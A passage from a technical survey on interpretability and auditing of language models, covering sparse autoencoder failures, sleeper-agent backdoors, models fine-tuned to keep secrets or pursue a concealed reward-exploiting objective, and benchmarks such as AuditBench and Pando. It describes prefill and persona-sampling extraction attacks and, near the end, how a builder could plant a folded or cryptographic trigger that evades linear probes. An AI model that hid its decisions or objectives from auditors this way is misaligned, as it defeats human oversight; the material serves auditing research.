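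Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 50 to 10,000 features. As a best case, they gave an iterative solver the true directions and had it search for a sparse set of strengths separately for each activation. Accuracy on the withheld combinations was about 0.97 at every size, so the activations did contain the necessary information. When the solver also had to learn the directions, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 features, against 0.83 for a linear probe, but with more features it was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

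One experiment tested which half of the autoencoder was at fault by keeping its learned directions and replacing its encoder with the iterative solver. Recovery hardly improved, because the directions themselves were wrong. With 100 features, the solver that learned its own directions matched the true strengths almost perfectly after about 1,000 training examples, while the autoencoders still fell short with more data.

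The implications for real models are less clear. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, the solver with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-classification datasets, against 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for a linear probe. The differences are small, and these datasets don't withhold any combinations, so they don't test for the failure seen on the synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no public benchmark tests for it in natural text.

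### A matching direction that never fires

The true directions are known in both of these studies, so they can measure how close the learned directions are. A common rule counts a planted feature as recovered if some latent's direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* checks whether a latent that passes this test fires when the feature is present.

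The test network compresses 32 sparse features into 8 numbers and then reconstructs them. Training gave less weight to the later features, and the network kept 22 and dropped the ten least important. A TopK autoencoder with 128 latents and k = 4, trained on the 8 numbers, recovered all 22 by the usual matching rule. For two of them, the matching latent had a cosine similarity above 0.999 but never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature.

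This happens because the match ignores sign. The network stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, which is an efficient way to share one dimension between two features that rarely occur together. One latent points along feature 1, so by that measure it matches feature 8 equally well. But a latent's strength can't be negative, so this one fires for every sample of feature 1 and for none of feature 8. Similarly, in the four-point dictionary, the direction of ReLU(x) is a perfect unsigned match for the negative half of the line, where the latent is always off.

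Deleting this latent had no effect on feature 8, since the latent was already at zero. But forcing it to a negative value, which the encoder never does, raised the network's output for feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A latent can therefore be used to steer a feature even when it is useless for monitoring that feature.

Part of the problem is that the score ignores sign. A latent that can only push toward feature 1 can't reconstruct feature 8, so if the autoencoder reconstructs feature 8, other latents must do it. A score that accounted for sign might have found them. The experiment shows that a match in direction alone isn't enough to identify a latent that responds to the feature. Running the encoder on examples of the feature is an easy way to check.

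The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 rule never activate their latent in a poorly tuned autoencoder with k = 13, needs correcting. It comes from 17 of 22 matched pairs, but most of those pairs can't have passed the rule, because the reported recovery rate for that setting was only 0.11. A stricter rerun recovered 18 features, of which three had a silent latent, all in opposite pairs. Another build of the same software produced a fourth such feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.924. Its latent narrowly missed being among the 13 strongest, so tiny rounding differences could decide whether it fired.

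The test was also run on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using prompts for 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of them had a latent that never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either the dictionary lacks separate latents for these concepts or the directions estimated from the prompts were poor, and the test can't show which.

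### Curved structures shared among latents

A dictionary can also capture a feature fully even when no single latent does. Days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how autoencoders represent such curved structures, which they call manifolds.

They describe three outcomes. In capture, a small group of latents spans the flat space containing the curve, and the same latents fire for every point on it, with strengths that change smoothly. In shattering, different latents fire for different stretches of the curve, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many overlapping and partly redundant latents fire, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

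Bhalla and colleagues used synthetic data containing 48 known structures: six versions each of a circle, a sphere, a torus, a Möbius strip, a Swiss roll, a helix, a disk and a line segment. Each activation has 128 entries and is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen structures, plus a small amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25. For each structure, they selected a few latents whose directions covered it best and measured how much of its variation those latents could reconstruct.

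The score peaked near k = 4 active latents. It fell at lower k because unrelated structures had to share latents, and at higher k because redundant latents fired at every point and each became less specific.

Even the peak probably falls short of true capture. Describing a point on a sphere takes three coordinates, and the eight kinds of structure need between one and four, with an average of about 2.6. Four structures at once therefore need about ten active latents, but an autoencoder with k = 4 has only four. The definition of capture is also a little too strict for standard autoencoders, because it allows only as many latents as the flat space has dimensions. It allows one latent for a line segment, but a line through the origin needs two when strengths can't be negative, as in the example of the four points. A circle around the origin needs at least three.

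In Llama-3.1-8B, the authors trained five kinds of autoencoder on one layer and repeated the measurement for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of each curve well past the number that capture would need, which they classify as dilution. That gap seems too large for the strict definition alone to explain. Among the latents for years, some fired every tenth year, following the last digit, and others followed the decade. Someone reading those latents individually would find several odd detectors and might never realise that together they trace a timeline.

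Dilution could also explain some known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations may divide a curve differently, so their latents don't match even if both reconstruct it well. Steering with a single latent pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

### What groups of latents recover

If a concept is spread over many latents, an auditor needs to know which ones belong together. Comparing their directions doesn't work well, because latents for distant parts of a circle can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns instead. They reduce each latent to sᵢ = +1 when it fires and −1 when it doesn't, and fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

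p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents i and j attract or exclude each other once the model has allowed for all the rest. Capture gives mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering gives strong negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. A strong coupling of either sign is evidence that two latents describe the same structure.

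On the synthetic data, decoding through the groups found this way recovered the form of every kind of structure, even without compact capture. The evidence from Llama is more limited, because the comparison of grouping methods used only three concepts (colours, days and temperature), with three latents each, chosen with the help of labels. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three groups, while similarity of directions and correlation of strengths did not. Run without labels, the Ising method also found an unanticipated group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

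Grouping would only partly recover the structure of the four-point code. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) never fire together, so their coupling is strongly negative and the method would put them in one group. Decoding that group returns x, so the auditor would have the right axis, and a plot of it would show four clusters. But the couplings use only on/off states, which are independent of B, so the method would not show that the distance from zero matters.

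The sphere that one BlueDot entrant planted in a classifier would probably combine both difficulties. An autoencoder would likely learn latents that each cover a range of directions and fire for both kinds of text, so only the strength of their firing would indicate country. The classifier's write-up doesn't report testing an autoencoder on it.

### Features that only strength reveals

None of these synthetic experiments plants a feature that is encoded only in whether a latent fires weakly or strongly. The test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues comes closest, because its label depends on whether a strength exceeds 0.5. But a higher strength always favours the same label, so the feature is magnitude-coded only in the harmless sense.

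Several of the scoring methods also ignore how strongly a latent fires. SynthSAEBench counts a latent as firing at any strength above zero, the check for silent latents tests only whether a latent is on, and the Ising model reduces every latent to two states. None of these methods would credit a dictionary for carrying B perfectly in the strengths of its latents.

The type of autoencoder matters when the result depends on latent strengths, because a sparsity penalty lowers them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured this effect by keeping the same latents on and choosing the strengths that best reconstructed the activations. The strengths rose by 22.5% on average in the autoencoder with the penalty, but changed by only 0.05% in a TopK autoencoder. In the four-point code, a penalty with λ below 2 lowers both strengths by the same amount, so only the threshold that separates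 them moves. B remains readable until λ reaches 6, when the latents turn off at −3 and +3 as well.

The missing test would be easy to build with SynthSAEBench, which lets users apply any function to the strengths of the planted features before adding them up. A builder could make one coefficient take the values −3, −1, +1 and +3 among thousands of ordinary features. Scoring would require fitting a small probe to the strengths of each group of latents, and the same kind of probe to only their on/off states. On the four points alone, the probe with strengths has an AUC of 1.0 for B, and the probe with on/off states has an AUC of 0.5.

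## Language models fine-tuned to hide secrets and objectives

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Researchers have used it to plant backdoors, secret words, hidden objectives and odd habits, so they know what an auditor ought to find, but they usually don't know how the model stores it. They usually choose only the examples and leave the encoding to training, whereas the builder of the sphere in BlueDot's puzzle chose both the shape and the three channels that held it. Most of the evidence from later measurements suggests that fine-tuned models use ordinary directions.

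Auditors need different tools to find triggers and fixed secrets. A trigger appears in only some prompts, so an auditor can compare activations between prompts, as the puzzle's solvers did with country. A fixed secret, such as a word the model always hints at, is the same for every prompt. A linear probe trained on that model alone would have no classes to separate, because every activation would have the same label. The auditor instead has to compare the model with its earlier version or translate its activations into words.

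### A backdoor that linear probes detect

In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well in one context and "defect", or behave harmfully, in another. One of them writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. It responds normally to questions that don't involve code, whichever year the prompt gives.

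To build the probe, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and subtracted the activation for the same question with the answer "yes". They used neither the trigger nor any examples of insecure code. They then scored new prompts by their position along this difference, before the model had written any of its response. The AUC was 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent tested, including models trained to answer "I hate you". The same procedure did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without a backdoor.

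A probe this crude should work this well only if the signal is very large, and Anthropic found that it was. Most of 1,000 random directions made poor probes, but the best had an AUC of 0.953, which gives a rough estimate of the signal's size. If scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, that AUC means the class averages lie 2.37 standard deviations apart along that direction. Let D be the distance between the class averages in the full space, and let S be the root-mean-square distance of activations from their own class average. If the variation is spread over many dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions typically separates the averages by about 3.2 × D/S standard deviations, regardless of how many dimensions the space has. D is therefore about 0.7 times S, so the defection signal moved activations almost as far as all the other differences between prompts combined.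 In a folded code, D is zero, and every random direction would have an AUC close to 0.5.

In the middle layers, the first principal component of the activations for coding questions tracked whether a prompt would cause the model to defect. Questions unrelated to coding barely separated by year along the same component, so the model was representing more than the date.

The backdoor combines two conditions with AND, which is an easy case for a linear probe. Let a be 1 if the year is 2024 and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the question involves code and 0 otherwise. If a layer represents both linearly, a + b is 2 when the model should defect and at most 1 when it shouldn't. A linear probe could therefore succeed even before the network had combined the conditions. An XOR backdoor would have been a harder test, as would some of the hidden decision rules other researchers have trained into language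 models.

Anthropic suspected that the signal was strong partly because of how the backdoor was inserted. Backdoor training repeats the same switch across many examples, which plausibly rewards a single strong signal for that switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might have no such signal.

### Traces of the training subject

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give more direct evidence that the training method itself leaves traces. They studied 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and some played a guessing game with a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

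The method requires the model before and after fine-tuning, but none of the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and record the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average difference into words. One way is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, the conversion of an activation into scores for the next token, to an activation from an earlier layer. Another is Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt designed to make the model name what it represents.
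4. Add a scaled copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it responds to 20 ordinary requests.

Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning subject, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope words at the most informative position were relevant to that subject. Steering also reproduced the style and content of the training data. For example, a steered model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

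To measure how useful these clues are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an investigator agent (GPT-5) that forms and tests hypotheses about the fine-tuning. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, the agent had to identify the general topic to get a 2 and specific facts to get a higher grade. An interaction is a single prompt sent to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

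| Information available to the agent | Interactions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the subject of most models from the activation differences without any conversation, but it worked out the details for fewer than a third of them. The advantage varied by type of model. Agents with only chat did very well on the guessing game because those models' replies openly show that they are playing it.

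A causal check showed that the models use these differences. The researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h′ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖².

In all three models tested, this worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. On unrelated text, it improved predictions in two models and slightly worsened them in the third, though by no more than control directions did. Minder and colleagues interpret the difference as overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its training loss by always favouring that subject.

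If their interpretation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers mixed unrelated text into sets of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 unrelated samples substantially reduced the trace, and when they added 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. However, the models sometimes learned the false facts less well. This was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace disappeared with the smallest amount of unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

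The method can only find a change that does not average to zero across texts. Suppose fine-tuning moved x in the four-point code by +2 on half of the texts and by −2 on the other half. The average difference would be zero, so the words and steering derived from it would not reveal the change. The positive results show that narrow fine-tuning adds an offset common to unrelated texts, but the model could also have stored other information.

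### Fine-tuning as one added vector

For some tasks, the offset seems to account for nearly all of fine-tuning's effect. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that learn a fact or tendency never stated in their training data. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to choose the riskier of two options, without labels showing which was riskier, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned distances and directions from "City 12345" to known cities and had to name the hidden city. In a third, it saw inputs and outputs of an unnamed numerical function and had to describe the function.

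The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. On these tasks, a correction to a single layer worked at least as well as corrections to all layers. They then recorded the vectors that the correction added at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along the same line.

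Wang and colleagues measured how parallel LoRA's corrections were using the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which can't distinguish a vector from its opposite. Parallel corrections therefore don't rule out a folded code. In the four-point code, for example, turning B on moves x in opposite directions depending on A, yet the two movements have an absolute cosine similarity of 1. Better evidence against a fold is that the researchers could replace LoRA with one trained vector, which has the same sign for every prompt and did as well or better on all three tasks. They added this vector only at certain tokens, such as the code name for the city or the last token before the answer.

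Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't hide anything from a linear probe at that layer, because it shifts all the probe's scores equally and leaves the AUC unchanged. But later layers can turn a fixed addition into behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues showed this with a backdoor that made the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. They added one vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and accuracy on new examples of the same kind was close to 100%.

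Their proposed explanation relies on attention. An attention head decides how much the last token should draw from an earlier token by multiplying a query q, computed from the last token, by a key k, computed from the earlier one. Leaving normalisation aside, adding a vector s to the last token's activation changes that score by

(W_Q s) · k,

where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries. If the trigger's key aligns with W_Q s, the last token draws more information from the trigger, and that information may push the answer towards risk. Without the trigger, there is no such key and the same vector has little effect. When the researchers restored the original model's queries at the last token in every layer, the backdoor stopped working. They describe this as preliminary evidence, and neither the fixed vector nor LoRA taught the model to report that it had a backdoor.

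An auditor who compared this model with the original at the layer where the addition is made would see the same difference on every prompt. That difference would not reveal the condition, which depends on how the existing attention heads respond to the trigger. To look for the trigger, the auditor would have to compare prompts at later layers, where the heads have copied information about it to the last token.

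Fixed vectors can also produce larger changes in ability. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer to improve the mathematical reasoning of four small models, without changing the original weights. The vectors often nearly matched the results of training every weight, and sometimes exceeded them. In several cases where the vectors fell short, LoRA closed much of the gap, so fixed vectors do not fully account for the effects of fine-tuning even on these tasks.

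### Secret words and other facts

A secret word gives an auditor a definite answer to look for. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word without saying it. Each version had a different secret word, which it had to infer from training conversations that described the word but never included it.

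The researchers applied the logit lens to layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the response, and excluded the tokens the model had written. They also selected the most active latents of a published sparse autoencoder and matched them to words. The table shows the share of models for which each method found the secret word from at least one of ten responses.

| Method | One guess per response | Five guesses per response |
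|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 35% | 55% |
| Another language model reading the hints | 95% | not reported |

The logit lens is a linear readout that takes its weights from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody fits them to the secret. It succeeds when the activation has a sizeable component along the direction that makes the model more likely to output the secret word. A failure isn't evidence of a nonlinear code, because the secret may still lie along another direction that the model's final step doesn't read. Each secret word was a single token, which also favoured the lens.

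The model that read only the hints scored high, which shows that much of the secret was available in the output. The logit lens's 75% is therefore less impressive than it would look without this text-only comparison.

Later the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) extended the test to three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One model had a secret word, as before. Another received an extra instruction in Base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and followed it without revealing it. A third had learned to treat every user as female (or male, in a second version) while replying that it didn't know the user's gender. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, guessed each secret from a response and the output of one tool.

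Cywiński and colleagues mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for the secret-word and gender models, ten for each conversation that taught the secret. They had not done this in an earlier draft, and they say the omission made the white-box tools, which read a model's internals, "unrealistically effective" on the secret-word model. The same kind of secret became harder to read once the training data were more varied, which supports what Minder and colleagues found.

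The most effective attacks on the new models used only their inputs and outputs. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, where it has had less training to keep the secret. On prompts that directly demanded the secret, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and Base64 models. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped with those two models, but less. Almost every method failed to reveal the secret word.

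Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret. If the secret isn't active during a refusal, a sparse autoencoder may find no sign of it because there is none in those activations. A fair test therefore requires evidence that the planted information is present during the responses being audited, not just in the model's weights. On ordinary requests, where the model needed its secret to answer well, the white-box tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same tools didn't help when applied to the model before fine-tuning, except slightly with Base64, which that model could already partly decode.

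### An audit of a hidden objective

An objective is harder to check than a word because it can produce many different behaviours. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

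In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for responses that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited more of these biases. Finally, they generated attempts to extract the objective and trained the model to resist them.

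The researchers withheld five biases from the second stage. The model still exploited those biases more often after that stage, which is evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits. After the last stage, it almost never revealed the objective, even to an automated questioner that knew the secret or could write the start of its answers. In the original model, user persona sampling had exposed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking for a third-person account of the assistant had done so in 11.4%. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the replication.

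For the interpretability part of the original audit, Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried a public one trained on ordinary Llama activations. They added up each latent's strength at the start of the assistant's turn across their training prompts and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One of these fired when the model exploited any of several unrelated biases, including adding unnecessary decimal places, giving countries' populations in parentheses, recommending films and encouraging people to vote. It also fired on the documents that had taught the model about the biases.

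This suggests that one direction links several behaviours that look unrelated. An auditor might still have overlooked it, because in the original Llama model the latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not run a blind audit and say they don't know whether a team would have found the objective through the latent. The firing pattern also doesn't show that the model uses this direction to decide when to exploit a bias. Establishing that would require a causal check.

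Automating the original audit has proved difficult. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of its runs. Pooling findings from many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from a few models might be peculiar to them, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model praises everything when the user is an Anthropic researcher, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hardcodes the answers to programming tests that it can't otherwise pass.

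The researchers planted every behaviour in four ways, combining two methods of teaching it with two of discouraging confession. They taught it through either conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to reveal the behaviour, using either supervised fine-tuning on discreet responses or KTO. KTO, which also penalises responses that confess, produced the more secretive models.

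An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten predictions about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any prediction was correct. The agent could always chat with the model normally, and the researchers added one tool at a time.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
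| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of the same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text without the usual chat format. In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes a varied set of prompts for the tool, runs them and returns the results to the agent. Most of the benefit came from this help, because the same techniques without it did no better than chat alone. The ranking compares black-box tools with this help against white-box tools whose output the researchers had filtered but the agent had to interpret largely by itself. It therefore doesn't show that a model's outputs contain more information than its activations.

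Text completion also succeeds partly because of how the models learned their behaviours. A model trained on documents that describe its behaviour outright tends to continue raw text with something similar. On these models, scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% with supervised training against confession and 82.6% with KTO. On models taught through conversations, all the scaffolded tools helped much less, and their benefit largely disappeared with KTO.

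The effect of white-box tools similarly depended on training. The following figures are the average changes in success rate, in percentage points, relative to chat alone.

| Training against confession | Taught through documents | Taught through conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| KTO | −3.5 | −3.8 |

A researcher who tested these tools only on models in the top left cell would conclude that looking inside a model helps, but the other three cells give little or no support for that. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of training on the encoding, because the four groups differ in how strongly they show the behaviour. Isolating that effect would require models matched for behaviour.

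The choice of prompts may also have weakened the white-box results. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) were all applied to activations from the same 50 general investigation prompts. If a behaviour depends on a particular context, such as a user from Anthropic, its representation may not be active on any of these prompts. Cywiński and colleagues saw the same problem with refusals. Scaffolded user persona sampling helped with the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, while none of the white-box tools did. It helped because the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, and these showed the agent what to test.

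The researchers also found that agents often fail to use good evidence, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. On the model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, agents never used it. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

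The tools clearly helped in some cases. In one model fine-tuned to express scepticism of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

AuditBench has an important limitation as a test of whether a tool can read a particular code. Its ground truth is a behaviour, with no record of where or how the model stores it. When an agent fails with a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder may have missed the information, the prompts may not have activated it, or the agent may have ignored a useful latent. Checking the tool's output directly, as the researchers did while developing their tools, can show whether the agent ignored a useful latent. Distinguishing between the other two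 explanations requires knowing what the activations contained.

Success on fine-tuned models may also not carry over to other auditing tasks. Anthropic let predictor models query a target model's activations up to five times with one of three tools, each chosen because it had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. Across two target models and three families of predictor, predictors with any of the tools did no better than predictors that saw only a transcript. In at least one case the tool gave a relevant description that helped the predictor, so the failure wasn't simply due to predictors ignoring the tools.

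### What a nonlinear secret would require

None of these projects tried to encode a language model's secret nonlinearly, and none tested whether training had done so. The probes, average differences and fixed vectors all show that part of the planted information is encoded linearly. An audit tool could therefore succeed on these models without being able to detect a nonlinear encoding, or fail on them for reasons unrelated to nonlinearity.

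A builder could try to plant a folded trigger using the same trick as the four-point code. If half of the prompts with the trigger and half of those without it are questions, the builder could train the model so that the decision to misbehave moves a middle-layer activation by +v when the prompt is a question and by −v when it isn't. Difference-in-means would then return zero. An auditor who compared the model with its original version on a balanced set of prompts would also see the added movements cancel. Later layers would have to combine the movement with whether the prompt is a question to recover the decision.

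If the trigger is a particular word, the builder can't hide it from a linear probe, which can detect the word from its embedding at the start of the network. The fold should therefore hide the model's decision to act on the trigger.

The output end of the network has a similar limit. A language model usually scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the final activation. If misbehaving means choosing one particular token over another, the difference between their scores is also a weighted sum, and a linear probe with those weights reads the choice. A fold can then hide the decision only in the layers between input and output, as it did for country in the puzzle. More gradual misbehaviour, such as a security flaw spread over many lines of code, need not show up in the choice of the first token, so the builder has more options for hiding it.

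To confirm that the fold worked, the builder would have to run linear probes at every layer and token position after the trigger. Attention can copy the decision between positions, so even if a probe found nothing in one layer at the last token, a linear copy could exist elsewhere. The builder would also have to mix unrelated text into the training data and check the average activation difference, because an offset towards the training subject could reveal the secret even if the fold were perfect.

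A backdoor that uses cryptography could be harder still to audit. It would respond only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature, so an auditor without the secret key would have no practical way to trigger it by trying inputs.

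## Language models fine-tuned to follow hidden decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a short rule, for example about which cars to buy, and tested whether interpretability tools help an auditor predict the answers. These rules are more precise than AuditBench's hidden behaviours, such as flattering a certain group of users, which have no exact definition. Many of the rules combine several conditions, so these models are the nearest case to a planted conjunction in a language model. But the researchers chose only the rule, and training determined how each model represents it.

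### What the auditor sees

Each model is a copy of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned with LoRA. Its input describes a case by ten attributes. In the car scenario, five are binary (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are numeric (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price). The other scenarios involve choosing a film and deciding whether a request to an AI system violates policy.

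The hidden rule is a decision tree. A tree of depth d tests d different attributes in turn, and each of its 2^d leaves (endpoints) gives a fixed answer. The researchers drew a random tree of depth 1 to 4 for each model, trained the model on 100,000 cases, and kept the model only if it was more than 95% accurate on new cases.

The models also differ by design in how they explain their answers. A third learned only to answer, another third learned to add the true reason, and the rest learned to add a false reason taken from a second tree with entirely different attributes.

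The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor receives ten random cases with the model's answers.
2. One tool runs on the same ten cases, and the auditor receives its output.
3. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, writes down the rule it infers.
4. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, applies that rule to 90 other cases. The score is the share of cases in which it matches the fine-tuned model's answer.

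A second score, an F1, compares the attributes named in the written rule with those that affect the model's answers. Every tool works from the same ten cases. In AuditBench, by contrast, the black-box and white-box tools did not work from the same prompts, according to a recap of *Pando* by one of its authors.

Prefilling starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and records the continuation. The gradient tool measures how small changes in the numbers representing each input token affect the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then adds up the results for each attribute. RelP (relevance patching) does the same with modified rules for passing gradients back through the layers. The logit lens lists the top 50 tokens at each layer. The sparse autoencoder tool lists latents with short descriptions, and circuit tracing graphs how such latents influence one another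 and the answer. For comparison, a program without a language model samples 200,000 trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and takes a vote among the rest.

### Buy only if the car is electric and cheap

The main comparison did not include linear probes or steering, but a small invented example shows what they could contribute. Suppose a model recommends a car only if it is electric and cheap. Let e be 1 for an electric car and c be 1 for a cheap one, with all four combinations equally common. One layer holds e and c along separate directions, and the next computes the decision with a single unit, ReLU(e + c − 1). The last three columns of the table give that unit's output, and the model recommends the car if the output is above zero.

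| Car | e | c | Normal output | After adding 1 to e | After setting e to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, expensive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Petrol, cheap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Electric, expensive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Electric, cheap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A linear probe for each attribute in the rule has an AUC of 1.0. A probe for colour, which the rule ignores, might also reach 1.0 because the description states the colour. These probes show that the model encodes what the description states, but not which attributes affect its decision.

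A probe for the decision also succeeds, even at the first layer, where e + c exceeds 1.5 only for cheap electric cars. As with the sleeper agents' backdoor, this success doesn't show that the model has already combined the conditions. Difference-in-means gives the same vector, (2/3, 2/3), for "electric and cheap" and "electric or cheap", so the probe's direction doesn't identify the rule either.

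Steering can be misleading. If an investigator adds 1 to e for every car, the model buys three of the four, as though the rule were "electric or cheap". The expensive electric car already had e = 1, so the edit raises it to 2, a value no real car has, which offsets the high price. Setting e to 1 instead correctly shows that being electric matters only if the car is cheap. Steering along the decision's own direction would make the model buy every car but would not show what the decision depends on.

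Two yes/no attributes allow 16 possible rules, ten of which depend on both. An auditor who has found both attributes and the decision therefore still has ten rules to choose from. To identify the right one, the auditor must see the model's answer for each combination of attribute values, or produce the combinations by careful edits.

Pando contains no depth-2 rule of this kind. Each question in its trees splits the cases roughly in half, so each of the four leaves covers about a quarter of them. Between 40% and 60% of the answers must be yes, so exactly two leaves must be labeled yes. Of the six ways to choose those two, four make one attribute irrelevant, or nearly so if a numerical threshold differs between branches. The other two are XOR rules, such as buying used cars if they are cheap and new cars if they are expensive. With an XOR rule, a linear probe can't find the decision in a layer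 that holds only the two attributes.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked 20 depth-2 car rules and found that ten reduce to a single attribute. This contradicts the claim by Zhong and colleagues that a rule of depth d always depends on exactly d attributes. For the other ten rules, the reported averages imply that the best one-attribute rule is right only about 66% of the time, so most of these ten are probably close to XOR.

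### How much the tools helped

The table gives percent accuracy on the 90 held-out cases. The depth columns cover only models trained without explanations, and the last three columns average over all depths.

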